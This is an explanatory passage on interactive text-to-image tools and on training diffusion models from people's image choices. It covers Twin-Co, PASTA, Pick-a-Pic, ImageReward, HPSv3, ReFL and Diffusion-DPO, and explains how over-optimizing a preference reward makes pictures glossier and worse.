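If the result is above a threshold, Twin-Co asks a question. In an invented example, the prompt is "a dog on a bus" and the threshold is 0.4. Captions about a dog, a bus seat and a birthday cake might have similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, which gives an ambiguity of 0.43, so the system asks. Without the cake caption, the ambiguity is 0.25, and it doesn't ask. A weakness of this method is that a white dog matches "a dog", so the score gives no reason to ask whether the user wanted a black one.

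Twenty people used Twin-Co for about 30 sessions each. Four was the most common number of rounds needed to get a satisfactory picture, but it accounted for only 21.1% of sessions. In a separate comparison, user satisfaction rose from 70% with two rounds to 85% with four, but only to 88% with eight, while the time doubled from 6 to 12 minutes. The system used an old image model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the times are a poor guide to current tools. The small gain after four rounds is still a reason to check the picture against the original aim before asking for another version.

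PASTA, another Google system, offers suggestions instead of questions. On each turn, it proposes several expanded versions of the prompt and adapts to the user's preferences, according to *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* (2024). The researchers first recorded people in such sessions. They used these recordings and other preference data to model what different types of user like and choose, then generated more sessions with simulated users. PASTA learned which suggestions to make through reinforcement learning on this data. According to the paper, human raters found it significantly better than the systems it was compared with. Google Research's *A collaborative approach to image generation* presents PASTA as a way to turn image generation into a conversation. The user mostly chooses among suggestions, so she may have to type her own prompt if none fits.

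### One picture in four turns

In this invented example, a librarian needs a picture for a poster about a winter reading evening. She wants to attract older residents but doesn't mention this in the prompt.

| Turn | What she asks for | What the model adds or changes unasked | What she does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "People reading together in a library on a winter evening" | A photographic style, six young adults, wooden shelves, a fireplace and snow outside | Likes the snow, but her library has no fireplace |
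| 2 | Crosses out the fireplace and writes "radiator" | The radiator's design, and white shelves instead of wooden ones | Accepts the radiator and overlooks the shelves |
| 3 | "A bit warmer" | A menu with three meanings: more orange light (preselected), readers closer together, or thicker jumpers | Chooses "readers closer together" |
| 4 | Outlines a small figure, types "a girl of about eight with a picture book" and asks for the wooden shelves back | The girl's face, hair and clothes | Compares the result with the first version and stops |

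The librarian chose the library, the season, the radiator and the girl. The model added the snow and the wooden shelves, which she noticed and decided to keep. She chose the seating from a list the model had written. She never considered the photographic style or the readers' ages, and the ages work against her aim. She could have caught this by rereading her written aim, or by asking for one version with older readers and seeing which she preferred.

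### How sessions go wrong

A long series of small corrections to the first image, with no second idea, is a sign of early fixation. The image may keep improving without ever becoming a good answer to the brief. The remedy is to put the first image aside and develop at least one different idea before choosing.

Drift is harder to notice because each edit looks harmless. In Park and colleagues' prototype, repeated edits sometimes altered unrelated areas or slightly reduced image quality. If each edit has a 10% chance of changing something elsewhere, the chance of at least one such change in ten edits is 65%. Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss the accumulated difference, so it is better to also compare each version with the first one and the written aim. Four of the 24 people in the HAICo study said ChatGPT had changed things they wanted to keep. When this happens, it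 may be easier to return to an earlier version and repeat the wanted edits than to repair the latest one.

People can also mistake a model's default for their own preference. A typical sign is that someone can't explain why a feature is in the image, or gives a reason only after seeing it. This isn't always a problem, because people discover real preferences by looking at pictures. But if they would have been just as happy with the opposite, the feature isn't evidence of their taste.

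### What the model keeps

Most sessions change the picture but not the model's weights. The librarian's corrections are in the image and the conversation, so unless the tool saves notes, her next poster will start from the same defaults. During its training, Twin-Co generated two candidates per round and used the preferred image and the other one as a pair to train the image model. In normal use, it only rewrites the prompt.

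For a session to teach the model anything, the tool has to record more than the final picture:

- the prompt, the marks and the image as it was before each edit;
- every version it showed, including the rejected ones, and which one she chose;
- whether she typed a choice herself, picked it from a menu or left it on its preselected setting;
- whether she was satisfied at the end or just gave up;
- her permission to use all this for training.

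Developers then have to train on these records, for instance by using the choices to build a reward model for images. Rejected versions are easy to lose. Guo and colleagues' participants rejected 105 images while making 48 stories, and none of those images would appear in a folder of finished stories. The record also needs a "none of these" option, since the version someone keeps may only be the least bad. It must also distinguish active choices from preselected settings. Otherwise, training will count every default the user overlooked as a preference, and the model will produce it more often.

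## Training image models on people's choices

Suppose the librarian asks for four versions of her reading-evening picture and keeps the second. If the tool records this, developers can use her choice to change the image generator's weights. The usual steps are:

1. Show a person two or more images for one prompt.
2. Record which one she picks, or that she has no preference.
3. Form pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected image.
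4. Train a reward model on the pairs and use its scores to train the generator, or train the generator on the pairs directly.
5. Ask new people to compare images from the old and new generators on new prompts, without telling them which is which.

### One pick, three pairs

If a person picks B from four versions of an image labeled A, B, C and D, her choice yields three pairs: B over A, B over C and B over D. It doesn't show how she would rank the other three. Because all three pairs come from one choice, clicking B by mistake could make all of them wrong.

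Picking one image from four gives more information than picking one from two, but less than three separate comparisons. If a reward model scores all four images equally, the chance that a person picks a particular image is 1/4. The chance that three independent comparisons all favour that image is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8. Training on the pairs as if they were independent therefore gives a penalty of 2.08 (the negative natural logarithm of 1/8), when the correct penalty is 1.39 (the negative natural logarithm of 1/4). An analyst who counts 1,000 picks as 3,000 judgements may also report a margin of error that is too small by a factor of up to 1.7, the square root of 3.

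One remedy is to give each pair a third of the usual weight. Another is to train on the four-way choice itself:

P(B picked) = e^(r_B) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B) + e^(r_C) + e^(r_D)),

where r is each image's score. Either way, all three pairs should go into the training data or all into the test data. Otherwise the reward model faces test questions about a decision it has already trained on.

For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) used real choices of this kind, collecting 331,955 images from users of Midjourney, an image generator that offers four images per prompt. If every set was complete, the images represent about 83,000 choices, which would yield about 249,000 pairs of a chosen image and a rejected one.

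### From Pick-a-Pic to millions of votes

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first large open collection of people's choices between generated images. The researchers built a web app for people who already wanted to make pictures. A user typed a prompt, saw two images and picked one or declared a tie. A new image then replaced the rejected one. In a pilot, this design led to more engagement and better agreement than showing four images without a tie option. But because the winner stayed on the screen, successive pairs share an image, and the training set has about 16 pairs per prompt. The researchers gave pairs from frequent prompts less weight to limit overfitting.

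For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired annotators through a data company to rate four to nine images per prompt for fidelity, harmlessness and match with the text, and then rank them. The comparison pairs drawn from one ranking overlap heavily, as they did for InstructGPT.

| Dataset | Size | Who chose | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic (2023) | 968,965 choices on 66,798 prompts | 6,394 app users | Outsiders guessed the user's choice with 68.0% accuracy |
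| ImageReward (2023) | 136,892 pairs on 8,878 prompts | Trained annotators | 65.3% between annotators |
| HPDv2 (2023) | 798,000 choices on 434,000 images | Annotators | 59.9% |
| HPDv3 (2025), the data behind HPSv3 | 1.17 million comparisons on 1.08 million images | 9 to 19 annotators per pair, plus Midjourney users | 76.5% |

These rates aren't directly comparable. The 68.0% comes from a scoring rule that gives half a point when only one side declares a tie, and random guessing scores 56.8% under that rule. The rise from HPDv2 to HPDv3 may partly reflect easier pairs, because Ma and colleagues added high-quality photographs and images from much better generators to a collection full of older images.

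Kirstain and colleagues call their reward model, PickScore, superhuman because it predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68% for human judges. Those judges were friends and colleagues of the researchers, and they didn't know what the users had in mind. The 2.5-point lead could also easily be due to chance, since the test had 500 examples.

The newest collections are larger or more specific. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a site where people compare images from unnamed models. The votes run from April 2025 to June 2026 and cover more than 100 generators. *HPSv3++* (2026) has only 212,000 pairs but separates how well the picture follows the text (95,000 pairs) from how good it looks (117,000 pairs). *PosterReward* (2026)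 covers posters and collects preferences from AI models instead of people. Older collections are also still used. *FestDPO* (2026) uses a version of Pick-a-Pic with 851,293 pairs, all of images from generators of the Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL era.

Building a reward model on more votes improves the image generator trained with it, but each additional vote helps less. Ban and colleagues trained the same generator with reward models built on different numbers of votes, and had an AI judge compare the results with the original generator's. The trained version won 53.7% of comparisons when the reward model used 10,000 votes, 60.7% when it used 100,000, and 64.2% when it used all of them.

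### Marking the faulty part

Suppose the librarian picks version B because it has the best light, even though one reader in the picture has six fingers on one hand. That choice counts in favour of the whole picture, including the hand.

Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, asked people for more than a choice. For 18,000 images from Pick-a-Pic, annotators did three things:

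- They put dots on parts that looked implausible or didn't match the prompt. Each dot covers a disc with a radius of 1/20 of the image height, which is less than 1% of a square picture.
- They clicked the words in the prompt that the image got wrong, such as "yellow" when the cat was black.
- They scored plausibility, match with the text, beauty and overall quality from 1 to 5.

Three people annotated each image. The researchers averaged the scores and the dots, and took a majority vote on the words. On about 85% of images, the three scores were within one point of each other.

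Annotators marked faults that users' choices had not revealed. Only about 10% of the Pick-a-Pic images were free of visible faults, so in most pairs the user had picked one flawed image over another. PickScore's ratings had almost no correlation with people's plausibility scores (0.01, where 1 is a perfect correlation), while a model trained on the new annotations reached 0.69. Because that model also predicts where the fault is, software can repaint a malformed hand, for example, without changing the rest of the picture. Liang and colleagues also used the model's scores to select training images for a generator called Muse, and report that it then made better pictures, although none of the annotated images came from Muse.

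### From a pair to the generator's weights

Most of these generators are diffusion models. They start with random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture emerges.

Xu and colleagues use a reward model's scores to train an image model that generates a picture in 40 steps. The scores couldn't separate good pictures from bad ones during the first 15 steps, but generally could after step 30. Their method, ReFL, therefore stops at a random step between 30 and 40, predicts the finished picture from there and scores it. It then adjusts the image model's weights to raise the score. The model also continues its ordinary training on existing images, which limits overfitting.

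Diffusion-DPO, a method by Wallace and colleagues, skips the reward model. Direct preference optimization normally compares how probable the model finds each of two outputs. For a diffusion model that probability is impractical to compute, because many different sequences of steps can lead to the same picture. Diffusion-DPO uses something it can measure, namely how well the generator predicts noise. Software adds random noise to both pictures in a pair and asks the generator what the noise was. In simplified notation, the penalty is

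−log σ(−β T ω_t [(e⁺ − e⁺_ref) − (e⁻ − e⁻_ref)]).

Here e⁺ and e⁻ are the generator's squared errors on the preferred and rejected pictures, and "ref" marks the errors of the reference model from which training started. T is the number of steps, ω_t is a weight for the randomly chosen step t, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The generator should reduce its error, relative to the reference model, more on the preferred picture than on the rejected one.

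If both reference errors are 0.10 and β T ω_t is 50, the penalty is 0.69 at the start of training. If the error then falls to 0.09 on the preferred picture and rises to 0.12 on the rejected one, the penalty drops to 0.20. If the errors instead rise to 0.11 and 0.15, the penalty drops further, to 0.13, even though the generator has become worse at the preferred picture.

According to *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), the method approximates a comparison of entire denoising sequences. It replaces the true penalty with an upper bound, then the probabilities in that bound with noise-prediction errors. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a variant called D3PO, which takes its noisy pictures from the generator's own denoising steps instead of adding noise to finished pictures.

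Training directly on people's choices is simpler and takes less computation than training with a reward model. Using a reward model requires several large models and fresh images at every update, and it lets the generator exploit flaws in the score, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out. But a reward model can score new kinds of picture, while a fixed set of image pairs covers only what older generators could make.

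### Feedback during the conversation

Visual co-adaptation is designed to learn from what users say while they refine a picture. In *Enhancing Intent Understanding for Ambiguous Prompts*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,673 conversations containing prompts, questions, answers and images, and 30 annotators rated them. When a user comments on a picture, the system rewrites the prompt and edits the image by swapping a word, adding a phrase or changing how much one word counts. It is trained with reinforcement learning to choose and adjust these edits.

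With this training, users needed 4.3 rounds on average instead of 6.9, and rated their satisfaction 4.70 out of 5 instead of 4.14. There is reason for some caution about these figures, because the paper gives the trained system's score for matching the prompt as 0.45 in a table but 0.92 in the text.

However, the reward comes from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, rather than from the user's satisfaction. The text is the prompt as rewritten by the system, so the user's words affect the training only as the system interpreted them. If the librarian asks for "a bit warmer" and the system writes "warm orange light", an orange picture scores well even if she wanted the readers to look friendlier.

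In *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*, Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025) use a vision-language model instead of a person to judge whether a picture is safe. The model looks at the user's prompt and the resulting picture, then either keeps the picture or rewrites the prompt and tries again, up to three times. It first learned from examples written by GPT-4.1. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for pictures that a safety classifier accepted and that still matched the original prompt. The image generator's weights stay the same.

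On prompts likely to produce harmful images, the share of inappropriate pictures fell from 49% to 18% after one rewrite and 13% after three. An earlier method that looked only at the prompt reached 24%. The third rewrite also moved the pictures slightly further from what the user had asked for. A larger model balanced safety with following the request better. After three rounds, it accepted a picture in 89% of cases, compared with 15% for the smaller model. Of the larger model's pictures, 16% were inappropriate.

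These percentages come from two classifiers, one of which also supplied the training reward, so part of the improvement may only reflect pictures that this classifier happens to accept. The raters in DIVE often disagreed about whether a picture was harmful, and a classifier's single output doesn't show such disagreement.

### Why the pictures get glossier

When Ban and colleagues trained a generator called FLUX.2-dev on a preference score alone, the score kept rising while the quality of the pictures levelled off and then fell. This happened with both their own reward model and PickScore. Training made the pictures from a second generator, Ideogram-4, worse. Two AI judges preferred the trained version's pictures to the original's only 27% and 29% of the time, even though the reward model was based on 5 million human votes.

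AI models judged quality in these tests, so the results don't directly show that people's ratings fell, but the examples are easy to check by eye. The generator added generic decoration and left out things the prompt asked for. Other faults remained after the researchers added rewards for following the prompt. That version put garbled writing on a napkin when nobody had asked for text, and turned a picture in the style of the children's illustrator Elsa Beskow into something close to a photograph. Ma and colleagues saw a similar fault, excessively saturated colours, when they used PickScore to choose the best image over several rounds.

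A slight preference in people's choices can be enough to make a generator draw nearly all its pictures one way. Users of Pick-a-Pic tended to prefer images made at a higher guidance setting, which makes pictures more vivid. If people choose the vivid version of a picture 60% of the time, the reward model learns, by the usual formula, to score it about 0.41 points higher. Suppose a generator that starts out drawing half its pictures vivid is trained on this score, with a penalty coefficient of 0.1 for moving away from the reference model. In theory, the optimal result is to multiply the odds of a vivid picture by e^(0.41/0.1), or about 58. The generator then draws 98% of its pictures that way, although people chose the muted version 40% of the time.

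Ban and colleagues went through 205 of this version's failures and wrote rules against the two most common faults, garbled text and unwanted photorealism. An AI judge checks each picture for them. A picture with either fault loses any positive preference score, but avoiding the faults earns nothing extra. When the researchers instead rewarded the generator for passing the checks, it beat the original in 52.6% of comparisons rather than 63.5%. The judge also checks for additions the user didn't ask for, but only if the prompt is strict, because someone who asks for an Impressionist country road may welcome some flowers.

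People then voted on the final versions in blind comparisons. FLUX.2-dev gained 69 points on Arena's rating scale, so it should beat the original about 60% of the time. Ideogram-4 gained about 20 points, which implies a win rate of roughly 53%. The researchers' company runs the leaderboard, and the voters come from the same site as the votes used for the reward model, so the gain is real for Arena's users but may not carry over to other people.

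Older reward models are also less accurate on images from newer generators. PickScore agreed with people on 79.8% of test pairs from HPDv2 but only 65.6% from HPDv3, which has more recent images. HPSv3++ is meant to correct for this by adjusting the score according to the generator's ability and how far its training has gone.

### Whose taste the model learns

Kirstain and colleagues found their users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. Their training set has 583,747 examples from 4,375 people, an average of 133 each, and very active users count for more. The detailed marks in Liang and colleagues' dataset come from a smaller group. *ImageDoctor* (2025), which trains a later model on these marks, reports 27 annotators, or about 2,000 images each.

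Quality checks can narrow the range of tastes further. Annotators for HPDv3 had to match the choices of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs. The test is meant to exclude people who guess, who would have a less than 1% chance of passing. But a careful person who agrees with the artists on 70% of pairs would also fail about three times out of four. Ma and colleagues then trained only on pairs where the annotators agreed almost unanimously. This removes careless answers but also the pairs on which tastes differ most.

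Some recent projects model each person's taste instead of averaging everyone's. *Pick-a-Pic* records which user made each choice, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses this to learn separate preferences for the 631 most active users, testing each on 50 held-back choices. Occasional users have made too few choices for such a test. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) collected 75,000 ratings from 205 people, with 15 ratings per image. It also includes information about the raters, so that a model can learn how tastes vary and apply this to someone new. For the librarian's poster, such a model would learn her taste but not that of the older residents she wants to attract, because the tool never records their reactions.
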